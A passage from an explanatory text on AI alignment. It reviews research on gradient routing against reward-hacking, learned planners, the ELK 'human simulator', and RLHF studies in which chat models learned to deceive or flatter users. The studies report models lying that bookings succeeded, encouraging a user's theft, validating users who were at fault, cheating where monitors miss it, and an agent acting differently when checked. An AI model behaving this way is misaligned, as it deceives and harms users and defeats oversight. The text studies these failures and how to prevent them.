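A stop-gradient leaves a computation's result unchanged but makes training treat the result as a constant. If the designers put one between the trunk and the policy head, the head still receives the trunk's features, but gradients from the reward no longer reach the trunk. The trunk then learns only from the inference loss, and the estimate for the anxious users returns to zero.

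A stop-gradient in this position keeps the reward from changing the human model, but the policy can still use the model's estimate of tiredness against the user. The gradient on *w* is still 0.625 at the start of training, because *w* belongs to the policy head, and the policy still learns to make offers only to tired users and earn 1.5. The stop-gradient may even help the policy by giving it a cleaner estimate of tiredness.

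The designers could instead put the stop-gradient between the trunk and the inference head. The inference loss would then no longer train a tiredness feature into the trunk, and the inference head would become a probe of whatever features the trunk had learned from the reward. This loses the benefit of the auxiliary loss, and training on the reward alone may still produce the feature, given enough time.

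A stop-gradient also doesn't block influence through the data. If only customers who buy something receive the survey, the policy helps determine who answers it, and therefore what the human model learns. Designers who try several values of λ and keep the version that sells the most also let reward select the human model, through a slower outer loop.

The designers could also give the policy a separate trunk with no access to the inference features. This blocks forward leakage, but the reward still favours rebuilding the estimate from the remaining clues, as it does when a variable is deleted, though now without help from the auxiliary loss.

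### Learning through a model of the customer

A stop-gradient matters in a different way for policies that learn from the derivatives of a world model. In this method, the designers first train a network to predict how a customer will respond to an action, and freeze it. They then feed the policy's proposed action into the frozen network, calculate how much the predicted reward would change if the action changed slightly, and adjust the policy accordingly. By the chain rule, the effect of a policy weight on the reward is a product of three factors:

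The change in reward per change in the weight, through the action and the customer's response, is (change in reward per change in the customer's response) × (change in response per change in action) × (change in action per change in the weight).

The middle factor, which comes from the human model, is the rate at which the customer's predicted behaviour changes in response to what the assistant does. The training calculation itself therefore uses the human model for optimization.

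Suppose the assistant can set its countdown timer to any strength *u* between 0 and 1, where 1 is the full timer from the earlier example. The frozen network predicts a purchase with probability σ(*u* − β), with β = 2 for a rested user and β = 0.5 for a tired one. With the timer off, the predicted probability rises with *u* at a rate of 0.105 for the rested user and 0.235 for the tired one, so training strengthens the timer for both, but more than twice as fast for the tired user.

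Freezing the network does not prevent this, just as it did not prevent steering in the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues. Its purpose is to keep the reward from changing the world model's weights. Otherwise, training could raise the predicted reward by making the network predict more compliant customers, without selling anything more to real ones.

A better place for a stop-gradient is on the customer's predicted tiredness. If the assistant controls both the length of the session and the strength of the timer, this stop-gradient keeps training from rewarding longer sessions for the sales that come from tiring the customer.

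A stop-gradient resembles a path-specific objective in that both ignore changes in tiredness. But the path-specific objective holds tiredness at its default value, while the stop-gradient calculates all the other derivatives at the tiredness that the assistant's own actions produced. If sessions run long for an innocent reason, such as a thorough buying guide, the path-specific objective with a short session as the default strengthens the timer at the rested rate of 0.105, while the stop-gradient strengthens it at the tired rate of 0.235. With the stop-gradient, the assistant has no incentive to tire the user, but it still learns to exploit tiredness it has caused.

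This remedy also can't be used for a policy that learns by trial and error, which is how developers usually train chat models on rewards. Such a policy tries an action, receives a reward and becomes more or less likely to repeat the action. No derivative passes through the customer, so there is nowhere to put the stop-gradient. If a long session tired the customer and led to a sale, the reward includes that gain, so the designers would have to change the reward to exclude it.

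### Later words shape how a network processes earlier ones

In a language model, the backward leakage also runs through the conversation. The model computes activations, called hidden states, for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. The gradient of the loss at a later token therefore flows back into the computation at each earlier token. If the developers reward the assistant for a sale at the end of a conversation, training on that reward also changes how the network processes the customer's first message.

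Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tried to measure how much this matters when a model learns to predict text. They proposed two explanations for why hidden states contain information that is useful later. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes information it does not need for the current prediction so that it can use it for a later one. Under *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the current prediction, and this happens to help with later ones too.

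To separate the explanations, they trained ordinary models alongside *myopic* ones, in which a stop-gradient prevents the loss at one token from changing the computation at earlier tokens. A myopic model can still read the earlier hidden states, but training never rewards it for preparing them. The difference in loss between the two models, which they call the myopia gap, therefore measures the value of pre-caching. (Myopia here concerns tokens within a text. It does not mean that the system ignores rewards from later conversations.)

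The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparation clearly helps. The model receives a random number at each step. It usually just has to repeat the number, but occasionally it must add up a complicated function of each of the last ten numbers. This is easier if the model calculates the function as each number arrives. The ordinary model learned to do so, even when a sum was due at only 1% of steps and about 90% of the prepared values were never needed. Its loss in that case was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

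The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. With the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on a typical prediction. Wu and colleagues concluded that models of this size mostly leave breadcrumbs. They also trained a model that could not read earlier hidden states at all, and its loss was 5.33. Blocking the gradient to earlier tokens raised the loss by 0.12, while blocking both the gradient and the forward reading raised it by 2.05, about 17 times as much.

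That ratio shows that a stop-gradient does little to prevent a policy from using information that is already there. But in a second set of experiments, on Pythia models, the myopia gap grew with model size across a range of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Those models started from ordinary pre-trained versions and then trained on passages of 64 tokens, so the experiment is weaker evidence about models that are myopic from the start. Current chat models are far larger and hold longer conversations, which both suggest more pre-caching, though no published experiment appears to have made this comparison at that scale.

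Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on the loss, myopic training converges to a model that minimizes the loss at each token given a fixed past. One condition is that the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which is not true of real neural networks.

A chat assistant built on a language model uses the same weights to process the customer's message and to write the reply. A stop-gradient can keep the reward from adjusting the activations for the customer's message, but the reward still changes the weights through the reply, and the network then uses the changed weights to process the next message. With a separate trunk and policy head, the stop-gradient would keep the reward from changing any of the trunk's weights.

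### Routing each lesson to its own part of the network

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) describe a method that lets designers choose which parts of a network learn from each training example. The whole network still computes the output, but a mask blocks or weakens the gradient to the other parts. After training, the designers can delete the part that learned what they want removed.

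Their simplest experiment uses a shared representation much like the assistant's trunk. They trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images. Examples of the digits 0 to 4 could update only the first half of the 32 numbers, and examples of 5 to 9 only the second half. They then trained a new decoder to reconstruct all the digits from the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same image every time, because the second half lacked the information. This doesn't happen by default, since a network trained on only one group of digits also learns to encode the other group fairly well.

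A second finding matters more for human models, because designers will never be able to label every case of steering. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model on children's stories and directed what it learned from stories about trees and forests to extra neurons. Labelling only some of these stories and then deleting the neurons removed more of the knowledge than leaving the labelled stories out of training, although it also made the model worse at other stories. They call the effect *absorption*. Once part of the network has learned something from the labelled examples, it also helps with similar unlabelled ones, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

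They also tested gradient routing with rewards. An agent on a five-by-five grid could move to a diamond, which the designers wanted, or to a ghost, which they didn't. The designers could check which square the agent had reached in only some episodes, and the agent knew in advance which squares they could check. Training with a penalty for reaching the ghost taught the agent to avoid it when the designers could check and to visit it when they couldn't. With gradient routing, the checked episodes trained two separate modules, one for each destination. The agent then used only the diamond module, and it performed as well with checks on 5% of squares as the other methods did with six times as many.

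Two later papers extend this to larger models. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changed where the mask applies. Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations, which disturbs learning in all the earlier layers that depend on them and still lets some weights outside the chosen part learn. Shilov and colleagues compute all the gradients normally, then discard those for the weights that should not learn from the example. They used this method to confine knowledge of biology to one part of a 254-million-weight model they trained on Wikipedia.

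Deleting the part of the network meant to hold biology knowledge gave a better balance between losing biology and preserving general knowledge than filtering out the biology articles did, but training on general knowledge was 6% slower. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of further training, about as much as after the strictest filtering and seven times as much as after a standard unlearning method. In separate experiments, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. This trend is encouraging, but all of these models were very small.

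In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply routing to models that learn from rewards, with up to 8 billion weights. They add two sets of new neurons to an already trained model, one permanent and one removable. An imperfect monitor flags some of the episodes in which the model scores by cheating. Flagged episodes update only the removable neurons, and the rest update both sets. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model earns no extra reward by cheating in ways the monitor misses.

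After training on an arithmetic task with an ordinary penalty for flagged cheating, Qwen3-8B cheated in about 26% of attempts in a way the monitor didn't flag. When the researchers used routing and then deleted the removable neurons, almost all the cheating disappeared, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems honestly than it had before training.

The researchers also trained a 32-billion-weight model to imitate recorded examples, half of which contained cheating. After routing, the model never cheated on the test tasks, even when a prompt told it to, whereas a model trained only on the honest examples cheated on about 30% of them. The methods differed little without such a prompt. The researchers trained only one model per method.

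Ward and colleagues report several ways routing fails. If the model comes to cheat all the time during training, it never practises the intended behaviour and so cannot learn it. The removable neurons may also learn skills the task needs, which are then lost when those neurons are removed. And unflagged cheating survives if it is too different from flagged cheating for the removable neurons to absorb it. Ward and colleagues are also unsure why routing works when it does. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled examples mainly updated the part of the network meant for them, as absorption predicts, but Ward and colleagues did not find a strong separation of this kind in exploratory tests.

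Nobody in these papers tried to separate interpreting people from steering them, which would be harder than separating digits. The shop's designers could flag sessions with tired users and let the rewards from those sessions update only removable neurons, while the inference head kept its own copy of the tiredness estimate. If they flagged every tired user, the permanent neurons would learn only from rested users, for whom an offer is worth −2, and the assistant would make no offers once the removable neurons were deleted. It would earn 0 per user, less than the 0.5 earned by the policy that knows nothing about tiredness. That policy makes all its profit from tired users, since offers to rested users lose money.

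If the designers flagged only half of the tired users, the rest would still reach the permanent neurons, and an offer to each of them would still be worth 3. Only absorption could then prevent the finished assistant from learning to seek them out. The removable neurons would have to learn the habit first and make the offers so reliably during training that the permanent neurons had little left to learn.

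## Planners that arise inside trained networks

Gradient routing controls which weights learn from a reward, but not what those weights learn to compute. The shop's designers might train a policy head to choose the next offer and end up with a network that compares several ways the conversation could go before choosing. If the comparison relied on the network's predictions about the customer, the assistant would be planning how to influence the customer, even though nobody had built a planner into it.

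### What counts as a learned planner

Suppose the assistant has to decide whether to start the countdown timer at eleven at night. It may have a stored response. Training strengthened the connection between late hours and the timer because the two together scored well, so the assistant now starts the timer without predicting anything. Or the designers may have given it a *built-in planner*, a program that lists the possible actions, runs the world model on each and carries out the one with the best predicted result. A *learned planner* does this kind of search without anyone having written it, because training adjusted the network's weights until the network itself compared possible actions by their predicted results.

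On a familiar evening, we might see no difference between these assistants. But if something changes, such as the shop adding a free-gift button, an assistant with stored responses needs more training before it can use the button well. An assistant with a planner can use it well immediately, provided its world model predicts how customers react to gifts.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Good results alone do not make something an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching.

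"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a trained network that is itself an optimizer a *mesa-optimizer*. Training improves the network's score on the *base objective*, which the designers write. The network ranks its own options by a *mesa-objective*, which is not written by the designers but is whatever ranking happened to produce good scores during training.

### Why training might produce one

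The main argument concerns whether the work of finding good actions happens during training or in the trained network. Training can store a good response to each situation in advance, or the network can search for one when the situation arises. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits, as Shah measured the information that narrows down a system's behaviour.

Suppose the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training can supply P bits in total. Giving the network the ability to do *x* bits of search costs *f*(*x*) of those bits. Training has to divide the rest among the N situations, whereas the network can apply its full search ability to every situation it meets. Each situation therefore receives

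(P − *f*(*x*))/N + *x*

bits. To see how this behaves, take P = 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = 10*x*², both invented. With 20 kinds of situation, stored responses alone provide 500 bits for each, and the best amount of search adds only half a bit. With 400 kinds, stored responses provide 25 bits, while a network that spends 4,000 bits on learning to search gets 15 + 20 = 35. With 1,000 kinds, the best choice is to spend everything on search, which gives about 32 bits instead of 10.

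They describe this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions, including that learning to search is equally hard however varied the environment is. Still, it offers a possible reason why a general assistant, which meets new people and new requests, is more likely to develop a planner than a program that sorts kettles by price.

They also argue that a planner can be a short description of a complicated policy. Writing down every turn in a long maze takes much more information than describing a general method for solving mazes. If training favours simple networks, it may find the general method even when it uses only one maze.

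Whether a planner arises also depends on the network and the training method. A larger network has room for more algorithms, and a network that can save intermediate results can search for longer. A penalty on computing time makes planners less likely, since stored responses are faster. Gradient descent must also be able to reach the planner through small changes that mostly improve the score, which is difficult if a partly formed planner is useless.

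Of the conditions Hubinger and colleagues describe, human modeling matters most here. People plan, so a network that predicts them accurately may have to reproduce some of their planning, and it could then use that planning to choose its own actions. If so, training the shopping assistant to interpret customers could help create a planner, even with no reward for steering them. Training on text written by people might have a similar effect. Hubinger and colleagues supported these conditions with theoretical arguments, not experiments, and expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

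### Boxes and chess pieces

Researchers have since found planning in networks that play games. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards. The network had no built-in world model or search procedure, but it had a memory and ran three rounds of internal computation before each move.

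The researchers counted the network as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To read out the plans, they trained probes on the 32 numbers that each layer of the network keeps for each square of the grid. One probe predicted whether the player would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would later leave the square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network must have computed much of the answer. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets.

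The network's plans also improved with more computation. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, its internal plan became a better predictor of its later moves. In some levels the network first planned a direct route that turned out to be impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists of selected examples like these rather than a measurement.

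The strongest evidence comes from altering the plans. The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They then edited its activations, adding the probe's pattern for "never steps here" to the squares on the short route and marking the first square of the long route as the next step. The player took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer edited, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random patterns of similar size. Similar edits to the planned path of a box succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random ones.

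Sokoban suits this method because the network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, so its plan can be mapped onto the board. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Their definition of planning, unlike the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, does not require an explicit objective inside the network. Bush and colleagues showed how to read and change the network's plans, but not how to read what it uses to rank them.

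In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a system built to win games rather than to test theories. Leela normally combines a neural network with search, but they studied the network alone. It chooses a move in a single pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* tests whether the network in Leela Chess Zero considers future moves when choosing its next one. It uses 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. The main method is *activation patching*, which replaces some of the network's activations with those from a slightly altered board and measures how much the output changes. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important for choosing the first. Patching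 that square in one layer reduced the probability of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. A probe trained on the network's activations predicted the square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

One component of the network also seems to carry information from the later move back to the earlier one. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, lowered the probability of the correct move from, say, 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

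These results come from difficult positions and cover a single line of play, so they show look-ahead but not a comparison of alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the same network considers several possible sequences and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies a lot with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess network, so finding look-ahead in a network does not establish that it determines the move.

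The network that Jenner and colleagues studied had also learned from records that an earlier version produced using built-in search, so it was imitating the results of planning. Language models do something similar when they learn from text, since people plan much of what they write.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, sometimes chooses the rhyme for the second line of a couplet before writing that line, even though it produces one token at a time. They replaced part of the model with an approximate copy whose components, called features, often stand for recognizable concepts. After a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the second line began.

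Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line, one that led up to "habit". When the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time, usually rewriting the rest of the line to fit. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

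Later studies of openly available models found much less planning of this sort. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words that come before it. A sentence that should end in "accountant" tests this, because the model must first write "an" rather than "a". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. Suppressing the features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely.

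The same models planned little when they wrote couplets. Editing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, for the tasks where planning reduces their loss most, and that larger models plan more. They suggest that learning to predict text puts little pressure on a model to plan, because training supplies the correct earlier words even when the model would have got them wrong. A model that learns from rewards for its own output must continue from its own poor choices, which may create more pressure to plan.

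Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the information probes can read with the information models use, in more than ten models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. When they replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme in up to 63% of samples. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did; they took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line. In the terms used earlier, the rhyme information at the line break was readable in all three models but active only in Gemma. So finding a customer's likely reaction inside the shopping assistant with a probe would not show that the assistant plans around it.

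Whether researchers find planning also depends on the method they use. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports a replication of the Claude result on open models, but also reports that methods acting directly on the activations passed between layers all failed to find planning in those models, although they worked for factual recall. This seems to conflict with the Gemma result, where patching the same kind of activations revealed planning.

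### From planning moves to planning around people

The argument that a learned planner would plan through people rests on three claims, each open to dispute. The first is that a planner searches over whatever its world model contains. The second is that the world model contains people if outcomes depend on them. The third is that a restriction on the training objective constrains the planner only if the planner inherited it.

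The planners found so far search over much less than their networks represent. The Sokoban network plans steps and pushes, and a Qwen model that plans for "an" may not plan for a rhyme. The shopping assistant might learn to plan the wording of its recommendations and never search over the customer's moods, even if another part of the network tracks them. Planners may not stay this narrow, however. The planning features that Hanna and Ameisen found were the ordinary features for the planned words, which are also active in other contexts. A planner that draws on general-purpose representations could also draw on one for tiredness, if training made that worthwhile.

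Whether the planner's model includes people depends on what training tested. The shopping assistant's sales depend on customers, but the assistant may predict customers well enough without representing their weaknesses. As Nayebi stressed, no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

Chess is the closest of these examples to planning through someone else, because a plan has to allow for the opponent's reply. In 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, the opponent replied on the square of the player's first move, often by taking a piece the player had sacrificed. A sacrifice works through the opponent's response, but a winning sacrifice in these puzzles works against the best possible reply, so the network doesn't need to estimate what a particular opponent tends to get wrong. The countdown timer's effect, by contrast, depends on how reliably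 this customer picks what they value. In the chess network, the square of the opponent's reply also lacked the unusual importance that the square of the player's own next move had, and the researchers were unsure why.

None of these experiments had a person in the environment. In the couplet studies, the models planned words without needing to predict a reader. The experiments are evidence that networks can learn to plan, but not direct evidence that learned planners search over people's reactions.

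Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the last claim, about the planner's objective, with an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. If every door in training was red, a planner that looks for doors earns the same reward as one that looks for red things. A maze with a blue door would show which of the two the agent had learned.

The shop could face the same ambiguity. Suppose its designers use a path-specific objective that holds tiredness at its default, and every training session ends after ten minutes. A planner that ranks its options by actual sales would then choose the same actions as one that ranks them by the path-specific score. Once the shop allows longer sessions, the sales planner has a reason to prolong them, because with the timer a tired customer buys 62% of the time and a rested one 27%.

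Allowing long sessions during training would not necessarily help. The path-specific objective also scores a long session at 27%, so training does not push the sales planner to stop. If even one customer in twenty left before the end of a long session, long sessions would score about 26%, and training would start to favour the planner that keeps sessions short.

It is hard to say which planner training would find. Ranking options by sales takes one prediction for each option, while the path-specific ranking also takes a prediction of how tired the customer would have been under the default action. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour simpler objectives, which points towards the sales planner. But the network is rewarded with path-specific scores, never actual sales, so its internal ranking should reflect the restriction, at least in situations like those in training. A planner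 might also settle on a proxy that matches neither sales nor the path-specific score, such as keeping customers talking, because talkative customers reveal more about what they want.

(Abram Demski, another safety researcher, has raised a related worry about inner optimizers in systems that train only on immediate results.)

Designers could check a learned planner's objective if they could read it from the network. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small and explaining planning or deception in the most advanced systems. The designers could instead build in a planner and choose its objective. Hubinger and colleagues think this would reduce the pressure for the network to learn its own planner. If the designers had to train a model to predict the objective, however, its predictions could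 still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

### The human simulator

A planner can also end up searching over a person's beliefs when its designers asked only for the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents this as a thought experiment in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One network, the predictor, works out what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a built-in search looks for actions whose predicted video people would like. Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good.

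The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere to predict the video. The designers therefore add a *reporter*, a second head that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to label confidently, and hope it will also answer truthfully in harder cases.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into terms people understand. A *human simulator* works out from the predicted video what a person watching it would believe. Both give the same answers on the training cases, so they have the same loss. When a person would not notice the tampering, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

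Labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator. If people mislabelled 20 of 1,000 training cases, a perfect human simulator would match those 20 labels and the direct translator would not.

In this scenario, a human model came in through the labels, which people wrote, even though nobody put one in the objective. A search for actions that the reporter approves of then becomes a search for actions that would satisfy a human judge, including actions that would fool one. The search thus uses the human model for optimization, which nobody intended.

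The shopping assistant could run into the same problem. Suppose reviewers read session transcripts and label whether each customer chose freely, and the designers train a reporter on these labels. The transcripts don't show the time of day. If the assistant holds its offer until the customer is exhausted, a human simulator will report a free choice, because a reviewer reading the transcript would label it that way. Any planner, built in or learned, that ranked its options by sales and the reporter's approval would favour such sessions.

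Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if it has one plausible way to fail. They do not claim that training would produce the human simulator, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. The direct translator has an advantage because it can use what the predictor has already inferred about the situation. But translation gets harder as the predictor's concepts differ more from ours, while simulating a human judge gets no harder.

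One proposed remedy rewards reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator uses only the video and the actions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter can earn this reward without revealing anything the predictor knows. The reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after watching the video, so its answers vary with that state. Where simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this strategy is also simpler and faster than translating.

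*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) studies the problem in language models, using probes to look for the truth in a model's activations when its answers may be false. Probes trained on human labels face the same ambiguity as the reporter, because in easy cases the truth matches what a person would believe. Experiments in which systems learned to mislead the people whose approval they were trained on test more directly whether this happens.

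## Systems trained on human approval

Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded their system directly for steering people. Developers of chat models instead reward replies that people rate highly, and they supply no description of people's weaknesses. Several groups have tested whether this training still produces systems that exploit those weaknesses.

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which reply people will prefer. They then train the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Some developers also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

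The RLHF objective includes a reward model, which is a human model because it predicts how people judge. The training signal therefore includes whatever makes people overrate bad replies. This makes chat models that learn to exploit raters weaker evidence than they first appear about whether optimizers rediscover excluded human models, although they show how much a learner can find out from ratings alone.

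### A gullible minority

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the chat version of Llama 3 8B on ratings from other language models, which played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers retrained the chat model with the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

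In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should go at all. In another setting, users with problems such as gambling, smoking or theft wanted encouragement and rewarded it. One simulated pharmacist, addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to keep an eye on the inventory. The original model had safety training and rarely gave harmful replies like these, but they emerged within a few rounds.

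Most real users would not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues changed the second setting to make only a minority of users *gameable*, meaning that they could give good ratings to harmful replies. Each conversation opened with a short user profile, which implied that gameable users were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

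Suppose a harmful reply gains *g* rating points from a gameable user and loses *h* points with anyone else. Giving it to all users raises the average rating only if 0.02*g* exceeds 0.98*h*, so the gain must be more than 49 times the loss. For smaller gains, the model had to learn to tell the two groups apart to get the gain without the loss.

The profiles made it almost obvious whom to exploit, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half of the users gameable. In one version the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and learned faster than when the profiles hinted at gullibility. The researchers suggest that the hint may make a safety-trained model more careful. Another version had no profiles, and both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the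 model could only tell them apart by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

This experiment shows three of the four grades of rediscovery. The distinction between users is implicit in the model's behaviour. It is active, because changing a user's traits in the profile changed the reply, and the model exploited it to earn higher ratings. Nobody tested the remaining grade, whether a probe could read the distinction.

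But the human model involved may be very small. "Users who like red reward encouragement" is enough, without any theory of gullibility. A simpler account, in which training reinforces whatever people have rated well after a given cue, fully explains the colour result. On this account, the search over people's reactions happened during training, and the finished model only has stored responses. The harmful habits did carry over to related problems and often to quite different settings, which a list of stored responses would not predict. However, a general habit of telling people what they want to hear would produce the same transfer.

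Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying to a gameable and a non-gameable copy of the same person. The model almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, and it often seemed willing to deceive users for their own good. It rarely expressed openly harmful motives. The researchers hesitate to treat this reasoning as a record of how the model chose its reply, since language models' stated reasons often differ from what drives their answers. In 2025 and 2026, testers saw some other models reason about how their work would be scored.

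### Safeguards that moved the problem

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user), so someone who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard was working.

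Next, they had another language model discard harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter mostly missed. Arbital's argument about patches predicts this pattern.

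Even without any safeguard, the trained models often scored no worse than the original on the public tests, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ. The models give harmful replies only to gameable users, whom a general test is unlikely to include.

The same behaviours emerged in Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google, up to the largest version, which has 27 billion weights. Williams and colleagues had no real users, and some of their settings are unrealistic, such as the tool that always fails. They also could not train reliably on conversations of up to ten turns, so their results come from conversations of one or two turns. Rewarding the assistant only for approval of its current reply, as short-sighted designs do, would leave most of these incentives in place.

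### When the model cannot tell users apart

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba, to comfort simulated users, and rewarded it according to how the user felt at the end of the conversation. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The model never saw this goal, and the opening messages did not reliably reveal it. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community votes on who was at fault.

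For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers among training users, the model became 3 to 4 points more likely to tell people who were at fault that they were not. It also said this more often to people who were not at fault, and it distinguished the two groups as well as before, so it had in effect lowered its threshold for giving this assurance. Asking for honesty did not help much. Averaged over the models trained where validation-seekers made up a quarter or half of users, the rate rose 11 points for people at fault who asked to hear the truth and 13 points for those who made no request.

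When the researchers stated the user's goal during training, targeting came back. The model endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than the original model with other people who were at fault. Replacing the stated goal with an arbitrary tag did not produce targeting, which seems to conflict with the favourite-colour result. But Zhang and colleagues trained only one model this way, and it learned a different way to earn reward.

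The earlier arithmetic helps reconcile the two studies. In the training environment that Zhang and colleagues started from, 24.6% of users wanted validation. At that share, a model that cannot tell users apart gains by endorsing everyone more readily if the loss with each of the other users is less than about a third of the gain with each validation-seeker. If only 2% wanted validation, the loss would have to be less than a forty-ninth of the gain.

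Hiding tiredness from the shopping assistant is therefore unlikely to help much. In the warranty example, the best policy without information about tiredness was to make the offer to everybody. Hiding the cue keeps tired customers from being singled out, but it puts rested customers under the same pressure.

The model with hidden goals barely reaches the first grade. An outsider could estimate the share of validation-seekers in training from how far the standard had dropped, but could learn nothing about any particular user from the model's behaviour. Reinforcing whatever people rate well on average fully explains that behaviour.

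Zhang and colleagues also tested publicly released models that other groups had trained for empathy. Five of the six usable ones were more likely than the models they were built from to endorse people who were at fault and had asked for honesty. This comparison is weaker, because each released model differs from its starting point in several ways. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that two particular models would show the effect, but only one clearly did.

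### Persuading the people who check

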